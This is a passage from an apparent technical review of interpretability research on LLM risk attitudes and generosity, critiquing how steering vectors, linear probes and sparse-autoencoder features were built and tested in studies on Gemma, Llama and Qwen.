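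For the other comparison, Zhu and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations for 20 risk words, such as "gamble", "danger" and "peril", and subtracted the average for 19 safety words, such as "certainty" and "shelter". This is a weak baseline. The risk list includes "loss" and the safety list includes "gain", so the vector partly contrasts bad outcomes with good ones, and steering toward danger could make a model cautious as easily as bold. Beating it is therefore weak evidence of how a choice-based vector would compare with one built from persona prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues provide better evidence, since their vectors from descriptions of risk-takers had no clear effect on behaviour.

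### Steering four gambles

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices that psychologists have long used to show how people's risk attitudes change with the odds and with whether the outcome is a gain or a loss.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Expected value of gamble | Usual human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | $3,200 | Sure amount |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $5 | Gamble |
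| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 | Gamble |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 | Sure amount |

These differ from the gambles used to build the vectors, which involved no losses and no prize above $100. An effect on all four would be evidence of some transfer, though only to other choices between lotteries.

Steering used coefficients from −900 to 900, applied at every token position. To choose a layer, Zhu and colleagues defined steerability as

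S = ¼ · Σ [p₊(zᵢ) − p₋(zᵢ)]

where p₊ is the probability that Gemma takes gamble i at c = 900 and p₋ is the same probability at c = −900. If steering up made Gemma take every gamble 90% of the time and steering down cut this to 20%, S would be 0.7. The best layer was 39 for both choice-based vectors and 41 for the word contrast, all close to the output.

At these layers, the word contrast had little effect. Both choice-based vectors made Gemma more likely to gamble when c was positive and more likely to take the sure amount when c was negative. Zhu and colleagues plot these changes without stating their size or testing their significance. They claim overall that the chain gave more control than the certainty equivalent, but they describe both as effective for choices and don't quantify a difference. Asking the model for a price may therefore work about as well as a chain of 3,000 choices.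 The same vectors also changed Gemma's ratings of everyday risks and its free text.

Several features of the test probably make the result look stronger than it is. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer using the same four gambles on which they then reported the effect. The effect is also an average over those gambles, so the vector may work on only one or two of them. And they did not compare the vector with random vectors, which matters because it is unknown how large a push of 900 is relative to Gemma's ordinary activations.

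The order of the options could matter too. Zhu and colleagues randomised it when building the map, but they don't describe doing so for the test gambles, and their sample prompt lists the gamble as option A. If the gamble was always A, a vector that made Gemma more likely to answer "A" would look the same as one that made it more willing to take risks. Steering near the output makes it easier to produce a bias toward "A", because activations there affect the answer more directly.

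A replication on the smaller Gemma-2-2B raises the same question. That model chose the gamble with 100% probability in all four cases, and the vectors had negligible effects at most. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, but a ceiling only prevents increases, so negative steering should still have lowered the probability. The model's preference for the gamble may have been so strong that even a large change in log-odds left the probability near 100%. Measuring log-odds, as Kocielnik and colleagues did, would reveal such a change. Alternatively, the model may have answered "A" regardless of the gamble.

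### Liking a gamble and tolerating risk

The chain measures Gemma's preference for each gamble, and most of the variation in that preference has little to do with risk attitude. Any agent who prefers more money to less, however cautious, will prefer a higher chance of getting $100 instead of $0.

The utility function from earlier shows how small the difference can be. Scale utility so that u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The expected utility of a gamble is then

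U = p₁₀₀ + m · p₅₀

where p₁₀₀ and p₅₀ are the chances of winning $100 and $50, and m = 0.5^(1−r). A risk-neutral agent has m = 0.5, and a risk-averse agent with r = 0.5 has m = 0.71. Over gambles spread evenly across the triangle, the utilities of these two agents have a correlation of 0.97. Even a strongly risk-seeking agent with r = −1, for whom m = 0.25, has a correlation of 0.87 with the risk-averse one. A regression on the same activations would therefore find a similar direction whichever of these agents had made the choices.

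The gap between a gamble's certainty equivalent and its expected value reflects risk attitude more clearly than the certainty equivalent alone. Zhu and colleagues had the data to use this gap as the regression target, but they used the certainty equivalent.

Still, the vector seems to do more than make every option more appealing. Zhu and colleagues added it to every token, including those that describe the sure amount, so a general increase in appeal should have roughly cancelled out. The prompt that produced the activations asked how appealing a "gambling game" was, so the vector may include a liking for gambling itself, which is closer to a risk attitude.

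A choice between two gambles would help distinguish these possibilities. A 90% chance of $60 and a 45% chance of $120 both have an expected value of $54. A general liking for gambling favours neither, while a greater tolerance for risk favours the 45% chance.

Researchers could also steer individual options. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. They then added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, running every pair in both orders. The probability of choosing the first task went from about 1% at the lowest coefficient to about 99% at the highest, while a random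 direction of the same size had no effect. The largest vector they added was only 6% of the typical length of the residual stream.

For Zhu and colleagues' vector, this would mean adding it only to the words "a sure $3,000". Gemma should then choose the sure amount more often if the vector represents the appeal of an option, but not if it represents tolerance for risk. Risk tolerance is a property of the agent rather than of an option, and more of it gives no reason to prefer a sure amount.

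### Labelling trials by the option chosen

Fan and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B their lottery, a choice between a sure 50 tokens and an even chance of n tokens, with different values of n. They labelled each trial "high risk-taking" if the model took the gamble and "low risk-taking" if it didn't, then trained a probe to predict the label from the model's activation at the final token.

The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation into a probability:

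P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Fan and colleagues standardised the activations first and trained a separate probe at each of several layers. The probe at layer 48 of 80 predicted best, with 82% accuracy on held-out trials from the preference games. They scaled the weights to length one and used them as the steering vector. Adding this vector moved the switching point over a wide range.

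They considered labelling by switching point but labelled by choice instead, partly to avoid getting the sign wrong. They argue that a risk-seeking agent takes the gamble even when the prize is small. Its switching point is therefore low, and labelling high switching points as high risk-taking would have reversed the direction. Labelling by choice avoids this mistake because the risky choices themselves define the high-risk class.

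Fan and colleagues' "agents" are all the same model with the same prompt and different random seeds, so they lack the different risk attitudes that would make this approach work. In their main lottery run, the unsteered model switched to the gamble at a prize of about 125, which corresponds to r ≈ 0.24. Most of its risky choices therefore came from trials with large prizes, where even a fairly cautious agent would gamble. As a result, the two classes differ mainly in how generous the gamble was.

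### The prize and the coming answer

The probe's input depends only on the prize, which is a more serious problem than an ordinary correlation between prize and choice. Fan and colleagues describe the final-token activation as a summary of the prompt, and only the prize varies between their prompts. The random seed affects which answer the model samples, but the model computes the activation before sampling. All agents offered the same prize therefore have the same activation (apart from rounding in the computation), whether or not they gamble, so the probe can't distinguish bold agents from cautious ones.

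If the recorded text instead included the model's answer, the probe would have a different shortcut, since the final token would follow the words "Risky Option" or "Safe Option". Either way, the probe could succeed without any information about risk attitude.

A probe could easily reach 82% accuracy using only the prize. In Fan and colleagues' main runs, prizes went from 10 to 180 in steps of 5. If the model switched sharply from the safe option to the gamble at 125, always predicting "safe" would be right about two-thirds of the time, and predicting "gamble" for every prize above the switch would be right almost always. Random choices near the switch would lower both figures. Fan and colleagues don't compare the probe with a rule that uses only the prize. Testing on held-out trials doesn't do much to rule out this explanation, because other trials with the same prize can remain in the training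 set.

In a replication on Qwen-2-7B, the best layer reached a cross-validation score of 0.99. A model that nearly always switches at the same prize would also be easy to predict, so the high score is not necessarily stronger evidence.

Fan and colleagues also found that, at every steering target, probe scores were higher on trials where the model chose the risky option than on trials where it chose the safe one. They conclude that the direction captures preference-related variation. However, a probe that tracked only the prize would produce the same pattern, because the model gambles more often when the prize is higher.

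Successful steering doesn't show that the direction represents a risk attitude. If the direction represents a large prize, adding it may make the model treat a prize of 80 like one of 130, so it gambles at lower prizes. If the direction represents the answer "Risky Option", adding it makes that answer more likely at any prize. Unlike a change in risk attitude, either could lead the model to take a gamble with a prize below 50, which is a dominated option.

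The probe for the ultimatum game has the same flaw. Fan and colleagues label its trials by acceptance or rejection while the size of the offer varies, so the probe may have learned to distinguish good offers from bad ones.

Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors with the largest effects on behaviour raise a similar doubt. In their card task, the prompt gives the number of loss cards in a deck of 32, the points a good card adds and the points a loss card subtracts. The model then says how many cards it would turn over. For one vector, they ranked 32 such boards by the model's expected number of cards turned over and contrasted the activations for the high and low halves. But boards also differ in how good a bet they are. If a good card adds 10 points and a loss card subtracts 100, the first card gains about 7 points on average with one loss card in the deck and loses about 24 with ten, so any sensible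 player would turn over more cards on the first board.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers removed twelve directions for features such as task wording, quantities and response format. The choice-based vectors kept 74% of their behavioural effect, compared with 32% for vectors built from task instructions, so they contain more than a preference for large numbers. But removing those directions may not have removed information about how favourable a board is. The vectors also kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task, and a general risk attitude should have carried over from cards to balloons much better.

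*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) shows that a link between a direction and risky choices can come entirely from differences between prompts. It studies the realization effect, in which people take more risk after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, Walsh and Barkett built a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated settled outcomes from open ones, including on new prompts. When the model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, its wagers were about 84 francs larger for each standard deviation its activations lay further along this direction.

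Controlling for prompt features such as topic and the amount at stake reduced the difference to about 5 francs, which was no longer significant (p = 0.776). Within matched pairs, where little but the framing differed, the correlation was only 0.07. Steering didn't reliably change the wagers, and the median change was zero at every strength. The steering direction came from labels on the prompts rather than from choices, which may be why it had less effect than Fan and colleagues' probe direction. But the lottery probe lacks the same control for prompt features, which would be impossible to apply because each prize has only one fixed wording.

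### Holding the gamble fixed

A better design would vary risk attitude separately from the prize. Take two agents facing Fan and colleagues' lottery, one with r = 0.1 and the other with r = 0.4. Their switching points are about 108 and 159. At a prize of 130, the first gambles and the second refuses, although the offer is identical. At 170, both gamble. These cases separate the three things a probe might track:

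| The probe tracks | One agent, prizes 80 and 170 | Two agents, prize 130 | Two agents, prize 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize | Scores differ | Same score | Same score |
| The coming answer | Scores differ | Scores differ | Same score |
| Risk attitude | Same score | Scores differ | Scores differ |

Fan and colleagues' data contain only comparisons like those in the first column, where a measure of risk attitude should show no difference. The comparison at 170 is the most informative because both agents get the same offer and give the same answer. It isn't quite decisive, because the first agent would favour the gamble more strongly than the second, and a probe might detect that difference rather than risk attitude. Asking both agents to name a price for the gamble instead of making a choice would help, because the more cautious agent should name a lower price and there would be no "risky"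 or "safe" answer for the probe to detect.

Using the same offer in both prompts isn't enough to isolate risk attitude. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that does this for impatience. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, such as whether the model prefers $10 now or $100 in a week, and the same two options. They differ only in the answer letter already filled in at the end. Subtracting the activations removes the amounts and the delay, so a risk vector built this way couldn't encode the prize, but it could still encode the answer. Swapping which letter goes with which option across questions would remove the letter, but the vector would still contrast having picked one option with having picked the other.

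Finding agents with different attitudes is harder. Gilg and colleagues used prompts to change their model's preferences and checked whether the probe's scores for the same kinds of item changed too. With no role assigned, the probe scored conversations about harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than conversations about harmful ones. When they told the model to be evil, the probe scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. They had trained the probe only on choices made without a role, so it could not simply have learned to recognise the instruction.

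Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on the output of a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a text is about but doesn't make the choices. That probe still favoured harmless tasks under the evil role, although by less. This comparison measures how much of the result the wording alone can explain. The wording explained more in another test, where an instruction to lie was enough to reverse the encoder probe's scores for true and false statements. They also held out whole topics, and their main probe's predictions still correlated at about 0.83 with Gemma's utilities on topics it had never seen, compared with 0.87 on familiar ones.

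For risk, the equivalent would be to train a probe on lottery choices the model made without a role, then use it to score the same lottery after instructions to be bold or cautious. If the score changed with the model's willingness to gamble, the probe would be tracking more than the prize. It might still be tracking the answer the model is about to give, so the test should include prizes at which the model chooses the same option under both instructions. The instructions would also bring back some of the doubt about roles that choice-based methods were meant to avoid, although they would be used only to test the direction, not to create it.

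Fine-tuning could produce different risk attitudes with the same prompt. Researchers would train one copy of a model on cautious choices and another on bold ones, then give both the same lottery. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work in which models fine-tuned on risky choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking, which suggests that such training can change more than the trained answers. The training examples would need varied prizes, odds and answer formats, because otherwise one copy might only learn to output "Risky Option" more often.

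## Breaking the contrast into sparse features

A vector built from prompts or choices is a single direction that may mix a trait with a tone of voice or with the answer the model is about to give. A sparse autoencoder can split this mixture into features that researchers can label and test separately. Zhang and colleagues did this for the contrast between a generous and a selfish persona in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

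### From one difference to a list of features

Their two main prompts differ in one word. The model is "a generous decision maker" in one and "a selfish decision maker" in the other. Both prompts pose the $100 dictator game. At each layer, Zhang and colleagues recorded the residual stream h at the last token of the prompt and took the difference

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

The model has not written anything at that point, so δ can't include the tone of a written justification, which Sun and Zhang's altruism vector probably does include. But δ may well include the number the model is about to give.

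To split δ into features, they used OpenSAE, a public toolkit with a separate dictionary for each of the model's 32 layers and about 8.4 million features in total. Every feature i has a direction dᵢ of length one, and its attribution score is

Aᵢ = δ · dᵢ

A large positive score means the feature's direction points the same way as the shift from selfish to generous, and a large negative score means it points the opposite way.

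A feature can have a high score without having changed, because its direction may overlap with that of a feature that did. Suppose δ = (5, 0), d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 5 and 3, but δ would be the same if the first feature rose by 5 and the second stayed the same. Some overlap is unavoidable because each dictionary has 64 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions.

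The more obvious approach of running δ itself through the SAE and reading off the active features fails for two reasons, which Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) demonstrated in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* First, an SAE adds a constant offset to its input, and training fits that offset to full activations. A difference between two activations is much shorter, so the offset dominates the result. When they ran a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) through an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the two strongest features were the same as for a vector of zeros, at similar strengths. Second, an SAE can't give a feature a negative strength. About 51% of the features active on their prompts were more active on the non-corrigible side, and all of these came out as zero.

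The attribution score avoids both problems, because it compares δ with each direction without encoding it and because it can be negative.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the calculation for eight more pairs of prompts. Some changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, some replaced the adjectives with "prosocial" or "egoistic", and others reworded the task. They kept only features that were active on at least one prompt in every pair, had one of the 1,000 largest scores in their layer by absolute value, and had scores of the same sign throughout. Of these, they took the 2,048 with the largest average scores, about 0.024% of all features. Most are in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

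No adjective appears in all nine pairs, so a feature that only detected a particular adjective, such as "selfish", should fail the screen. But a feature that detected an instruction to play an unkind character would pass, because every pair assigns the model a character. The features that pass may therefore represent a role.

### Which features change the gift

With no persona, Llama gave the other player 46.4% of the money on average. The generous persona raised this to 49.1%, and the selfish one lowered it to 22.1%. People give about 28% on average in the dictator game, according to a meta-analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite.

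The two personas differ by 27 points, of which 24.3 lie below the model's ordinary level of giving. The contrast in behaviour is therefore mostly between selfishness and the model's default. An "altruism feature" found from this contrast may be a feature of the selfish persona with its sign reversed.

Zhang and colleagues patched selected features from the selfish run into the generous one, and vice versa, to find out which features affect the gift. Patching all 2,048 candidates moved the gifts strongly toward those of the other persona. Patching a subset of 655 had nearly the same effect, and patching the remaining 1,393 did little. So most of the features that are reliably associated with the persona word have little influence on how much the model gives.

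The subset consists of 328 features labeled "System 2" and 327 labeled "System 1". Under the generous prompt, patching the System 2 features cut average giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the personas. Patching the System 1 features cut it by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random sample of unclassified features cut it by 0.6 points.

These figures show that the System 2 group matters more for the gift, but not that the label explains why. System 2 features are relatively common in layers 21 to 26, and System 1 features in layers 13 to 20. Activations in later layers are closer to the answer, and the model has fewer layers left to compensate for a change. The random sample matched the System 2 group only in size. A stricter control would also match it by layer and by how much the features differ between the personas.

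To steer the model on a neutral prompt, Zhang and colleagues built a vector for each layer from the 655 features:

v = Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ

Here Δfᵢ is the feature's activation under the generous prompt minus its activation under the selfish one. This follows Mayne and colleagues' suggestion to decompose each activation before subtracting. A feature that scored highly only because it overlaps with others gets a weight of zero.

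Coefficients of 1 and 3 moved the gifts toward an equal split, and coefficients of −1 and −3 moved them toward zero. The same vector also shifted choices in other games. Even a coefficient of 1 can change the residual stream by much more than the difference between the personas, because Zhang and colleagues add a vector at nearly every layer and the residual stream carries each addition forward.

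### What the "System 1" and "System 2" labels mean

Psychologists call fast, automatic judgement System 1 and slow, deliberate reasoning System 2. Zhang and colleagues assigned these labels to features by checking which benchmark questions activate each one. Their System 1 benchmarks cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). Their System 2 benchmarks cover school maths problems (GSM8K), assorted puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and factual questions that take several steps (StrategyQA).

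They drew 30 questions from each benchmark, 90 for each system. If a feature is active on n₁ of the System 1 questions and n₂ of the System 2 questions, its rank depends on

R = (n₂ − n₁) / (n₂ + n₁)

A feature active on 40 System 2 questions and 10 System 1 questions has R = 30/50 = 0.6. The top third of the ranking became System 2 features and the bottom third became System 1 features. About half of the 2,048 candidates were not ranked because they were too rarely active on the benchmarks.

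The cut-offs are relative, so a third of the ranked features would have been labelled System 2 whatever the benchmarks contained. A feature can also be active on a maths problem without contributing to the reasoning. For example, a feature for dollar amounts would be active both in the dictator game and on a GSM8K question about how much a woman earns by selling duck eggs at $2 each.

The model also does not deliberate in anything like the way a person does. The amount Llama gives comes from its next-token probabilities after one pass through the layers, so a fair split takes the same amount of computation as a selfish one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels only summarise activity on benchmarks and do not imply human-like dual processes.

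They suggest, though, that the results fit theories in which people need self-control to override selfish impulses, because the features they associate with fairness are mostly System 2. The patching experiment is weak evidence for this. It inserts the selfish persona's activations, which may push the model toward keeping money rather than remove a restraint. Setting the System 2 features to zero under the neutral prompt would come closer to testing the theory.

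There is also reason to doubt that features selected for reasoning represent reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the tokens most associated with a feature into ordinary text was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For each remaining feature, another language model could write text without reasoning that activated it, or paraphrase a piece of reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature.

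Ma and colleagues offer an explanation that would apply equally to altruism. Suppose a passage of reasoning adds a fixed cue of size 1 along one direction, such as the word "wait", and varied content of size 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The two parts have equal length, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. A common way to make an SAE sparse in effect subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.2, from every coefficient and sets any negative result to zero. This leaves the cue at 0.8 and removes the content. OpenSAE instead keeps only the largest coefficients, which has much the same result. A persona word is a stable cue of this kind, whereas concern for another person can take many forms. Zhang and colleagues swapped in synonyms, which only partly guards against this problem.

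Zhang and colleagues also labelled features by the ten output tokens each most promotes. If any of the ten matched a word on a handmade list, the feature got that list's label. Among the "strategy" features, 67.4% counted as self-interested and 32.6% as fair. The self-interest list includes "low", "small" and "cannot", and one feature in this category mainly promotes "barely", "lowest" and "completely".

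Of the "sentiment" features, 89.9% were negative, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving may have more to do with avoiding feelings such as guilt than with pursuing moral satisfaction. But patching these features hardly changed giving, so they probably contribute little to it.

### How much room the baseline leaves

Llama's neutral average of 46.4% is about three times the $15 out of $100 that Sun and Zhang's Qwen model gave. Qwen's gifts responded strongly to positive steering and only weakly to negative steering. Sun and Zhang note that this fits earlier work on persona vectors, in which steering toward a trait generally worked better than steering away from it. Some of the asymmetry may reflect a model's starting level of giving.

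The comparison between Llama's selfish and generous personas depends heavily on the scale of measurement. In percentage points, the selfish persona had nine times the effect of the generous one (24.3 against 2.7). But if an equal split is the practical ceiling, the generous persona could have added at most 3.6 points, and its effect was three-quarters of that.

Log-odds are a fairer scale, since Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of prompts and steering add up in log-odds. Suppose Llama gives either half or nothing, as the same model did in Ma's study of gendered personas. An average gift of 46.4% then means that the probability of giving half is 0.928. The generous persona raises this probability to 0.982, and the selfish persona lowers it to 0.442. In log-odds, the generous persona adds about 1.4 and the selfish persona subtracts about 2.8. The selfish persona still has the larger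 effect on this scale, but by a factor of two instead of nine.

Zhang and colleagues' steering results in the trust game, where Llama sends little by default, are consistent with this. Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at c = 1 and 2.8% at c = −1, so positive steering had the larger effect in percentage points. But negative steering had the larger effect relative to the available room, removing 83% of the original amount, while positive steering covered only 32% of the distance to 100%. A claim that steering works better in one direction therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

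Besides having different baselines, the two experiments asked for different outputs. Qwen wrote a justification with its decision, while Llama gave only a number. The models may also differ in how readily they respond to steering. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how far steering moves models' scores on a moral questionnaire before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Tuning reduced this effect by a factor of two to four in four Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-7B, but more than tripled it in Llama-3.1-8B.

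Comparing two models can't separate these explanations. A better experiment would use one model and one vector, shift the baseline by changing something like the price of giving, steer in both directions, and measure the effects in log-odds.

### A risk-aversion feature in Gemma

Researchers can also start with a list of concepts and look for features that match. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) did this for economics in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, using Gemma-2-9B-IT and a ready-made SAE with 131,072 features at layer 20. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and having a language model describe what they have in common. When the passages come from general text, many of the labels are about recipes or sport.

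Chen and colleagues instead chose 46 topics in advance, such as Leverage, Monetary Policy and Risk Aversion. They had a GPT model write short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each topic, then measured every feature's average activation on each set of phrases. For each feature, they subtracted its average across all topics, set negative results to zero, and calculated what share of the remainder belonged to each topic. The score of a feature for a topic is

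score = average activation on the topic × the topic's share

A feature with average activations of 6, 2 and 1 on three topics has an overall average of 3, so only the first topic is above average. That topic's share is 1 and its score is 6. A second feature, with activations of 6, 5 and 1, has an overall average of 4 and exceeds it by 2 on the first topic and 1 on the second. The first topic's share is therefore 2/3 and its score is 4, even though both features are equally active on that topic.

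Chen and colleagues assigned each feature to the topic where it scored highest. They then removed features that were spread over too many topics and kept the strongest of the rest, up to 80% of each topic's total score. This left 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the dictionary. The limit on spread was loose, since a feature could respond to roughly ten of the 46 topics and still qualify.

A feature labelled this way could respond to articles about risk-averse investors without making the model cautious. Chen and colleagues checked the labels by strengthening a topic's features and asking the model for three economic concepts. Strengthening the Derivatives features, for example, produced words such as "option" and "call". This confirms that the features affect vocabulary, but testing risk attitude requires having the model make a choice.

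For that test, Chen and colleagues used Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of feature labels, to pick one Risk Aversion feature, labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts". They steered Gemma along the feature's direction at every token of the prompt, and Gemma chose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of US shares and US government bonds (Treasuries). For comparison, they told the unsteered model to be 10%, 20%, 30% and so on more risk-averse.

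Chen and colleagues made Gemma more likely to choose Treasuries both by strengthening the feature and by raising the percentage in the prompt. The probability rose smoothly with steering but jumped abruptly with prompting. They found the same pattern with a choice between a technology start-up and a municipal bond fund. Prompting GPT-5.5, a much larger and newer model, also produced jumps, even when the percentage changed in steps as small as 1%. The steering coefficients had nearly the same effect when Chen and colleagues reworded the choice between shares and Treasuries.

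The smoothness is probably not specific to sparse features. A model's probabilities vary continuously with its activations, so gradually adding almost any vector, including an ordinary contrast vector, should produce a smooth curve. Chen and colleagues compared the feature only with prompts, where "10%" and "20%" are different words.

Their scale also favours steering, because equal steps in steering strength are intended to produce equal steps in probability, while the percentages in the prompts have no such calibration. A strength of 50% is meant to move the probability halfway from its baseline to certainty. They find the coefficient c by dividing the required change in log-odds by the slope of the log-odds at c = 0. With a baseline of 20%, for example, the target is 60%, so the log-odds must rise by 1.79. If each unit of c adds 0.02, then c is about 90.

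The choice is only a rough measure of risk attitude. The prompt gives no prizes or odds, so r cannot be estimated from the answers. The prompt also describes the fund as higher risk and Treasuries as low risk, so a feature for caution could shift the choice towards Treasuries because of that wording alone.

### What else a persona prompt changes

Chen and colleagues argue for using a feature instead of a prompt mainly because the prompt also changes other concepts. They compared Gemma's features under the original prompt with those under an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse, and summed the changes within each topic. Risk Aversion rose most, but other topics also changed substantially, including Beta (how strongly an asset moves with the market) and Passive Investing (holding funds that track an index). The largest of these side effects was about half the size of the change in Risk Aversion.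 Chen and colleagues call this concept leakage. They also report cases in which a risk-aversion prompt led Gemma to choose a plainly worse project.

The changes are reported as sums by topic, so it isn't clear how many individual features moved. A rise in one feature can cancel a fall in another, and topics with many features get more weight. The analysis also leaves out the 94% of features in the dictionary that have no economic label, where an instruction about personality might well have its largest side effects.

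Some of the leakage may be part of being risk-averse. A more cautious investor has good reason to think about how closely a fund follows the market. To separate this from true side effects, one could add an irrelevant instruction of the same length, such as to be 100% more punctual, and measure how much the same topics change.

The advantage of steering also depends partly on which layer is measured. Adding one feature's direction at layer 20 leaves most other features at that layer nearly unchanged by construction. Later layers then process the altered activation, which may change many other concepts there. A fair comparison would measure the side effects of both methods in those later layers.

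Zhang and colleagues' patching results provide independent evidence that personas have many side effects. Changing one word in their prompt produced a contrast that consistently aligned with 2,048 features, and two-thirds of these had little effect on giving. Many of these side effects seem harmless in the dictator game, but the same features might matter in another task.

### Whether a few features work better than the whole vector

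If a contrast vector contains many irrelevant features, removing them should improve steering, but the evidence is mixed. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept only the SAE features that differed most between two sets of examples, then rebuilt the steering vector from them. They tested six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much steering increased the share of answers showing each behaviour.

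For vectors made by subtracting averages, the mean increase across the six behaviours was 19.7 points without filtering and between 19.0 and 23.3 points with it, depending on how many features the filtered vectors kept. For vectors made from linear probes, filtering lowered the mean increase at every setting, from 17.3 points to between 12.3 and 16.3. Each behaviour had only 50 test prompts, so one answer changes the score for that behaviour by 2 points, and the differences may be partly noise. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best setting for each behaviour, which makes filtering look more effective than a fixed setting would.

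Single features did better in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and moral concept, steering with individual features moved questionnaire scores at least as much as steering with the whole concept vector. However, these scores are based on models' descriptions of themselves, and some of Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors changed such descriptions without changing risky behaviour.

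Features that predict risky behaviour may also be specific to one task. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compares the 200 features that best predict risky betting in each of three gambling tasks. In Llama, any two tasks shared only 5.5% to 14% of these features. The features that best predicted chasing losses on a slot machine did worse than a random baseline on a mystery wheel game. Some of the mismatch may be because large dictionaries contain several features with nearly the same meaning, and a different one is selected in each task. Even so, researchers can't assume that risk features selected in one gambling task will predict choices in another.

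## What else the directions could encode

A steering vector can change a model's choices without changing its risk attitude or social preferences. For example, it might make the model name a larger number or favour whichever option comes second. These explanations lead to different predictions, which can often be checked using only the published prompts and results.

### Generosity or larger numbers

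Zhang and colleagues found their features using nine pairs of prompts, all of which required Llama to answer with a whole number x, the other player's share. The more generous answer was therefore always the larger number, so the selected features could represent number size as well as generosity. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which follows from the prompts in their appendix.

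Some of the features seem to be about numbers. One at layer 28 mainly promotes the tokens "zero", "0" and "Zero", and one at layer 23 promotes "split", "50" and "Split". Changing the sum to $20, $70 or $128 gives some protection against a feature that only promotes "50", because half is then 10, 35 or 64. It doesn't protect against a feature that promotes "zero", because zero is the most selfish answer whatever the sum. Layer 28 of 32 is also close to the final layer, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their interventions because it acts directly on the output.

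They also found that patching "strategy" features changed gifts substantially. Their word lists for this group include "0", "40", "50" and "60" alongside "keep", "share" and "fair", so patching the whole group doesn't show whether a motive or a numeral changed the gifts.

The same problem affects the test of transfer to other games. The model chooses how much to offer as a proposer, send as an investor or contribute as a group member, and the prosocial answer is again the larger number. A vector that only favoured larger numbers would appear to transfer to all of these games.

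Zhang and colleagues tested whether their vector shifts numerical answers in general by applying it to three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The answers are numbers, and each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1, although $2 comes to mind first. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to any of the three.

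This is good evidence against a vector that raises every number the model gives or disrupts its arithmetic. It is weaker evidence against a preference for larger numbers when several answers are reasonable, because each puzzle has one correct answer and the model may be nearly certain of it. Adding 2 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. The same vector could therefore greatly change gifts in the dictator game while barely affecting answers to the puzzles. Neither zero nor 50 is a plausible answer to any of the puzzles either, so features that promote those tokens would have little effect.

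A better placebo would be a task with a range of acceptable answers and no other person, such as dividing $100 between two of the player's own accounts. Zhang and colleagues ran two roughly similar tasks. In one, the model decides how much of $100 to put in an asset that pays double or nothing with equal probability. In the other, it decides how much to invest for a year at 10%. A direction that encodes only social preference should change neither answer, while one that encodes larger numbers should raise both. However, Zhang and colleagues included these tasks because social preferences may be correlated with risk and time preferences in people, so a shift in the answers would have more than one explanation. They plot the answers but don't use them to test for an effect of number size.

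The most direct test is to ask the model how much it keeps instead of how much it gives. Steering toward generosity should then lower the answer, while steering toward larger numbers should raise it. If the vector does both, comparing the shifts on the two questions could separate the effects. Let a be the vector's effect through generosity and s its effect through number size, both measured as changes in the log-odds of a larger answer. If the effects are additive, the shift is a + s when the question is how much to give and s − a when it is how much to keep. Shifts of 2.0 and −1.2, for example, would imply that a = 1.6 and s = 0.4, so most of the effect would come from generosity.

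Researchers could also use both versions when selecting features. The attribution score of a "zero" feature would normally change sign between them, because zero is the selfish answer to one and the generous answer to the other. Zhang and colleagues' screen for consistent signs would therefore have removed many number features if even one pair had been about how much the model keeps.

Sun and Zhang's altruism vector is less open to this objection. It was extracted from written answers to moral dilemmas that didn't require a numerical answer, and it still made Qwen give more. This suggests that a vector extracted without the number confound can probably steer generosity, but both the model and the vector were different here.

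### Altruism or fairness

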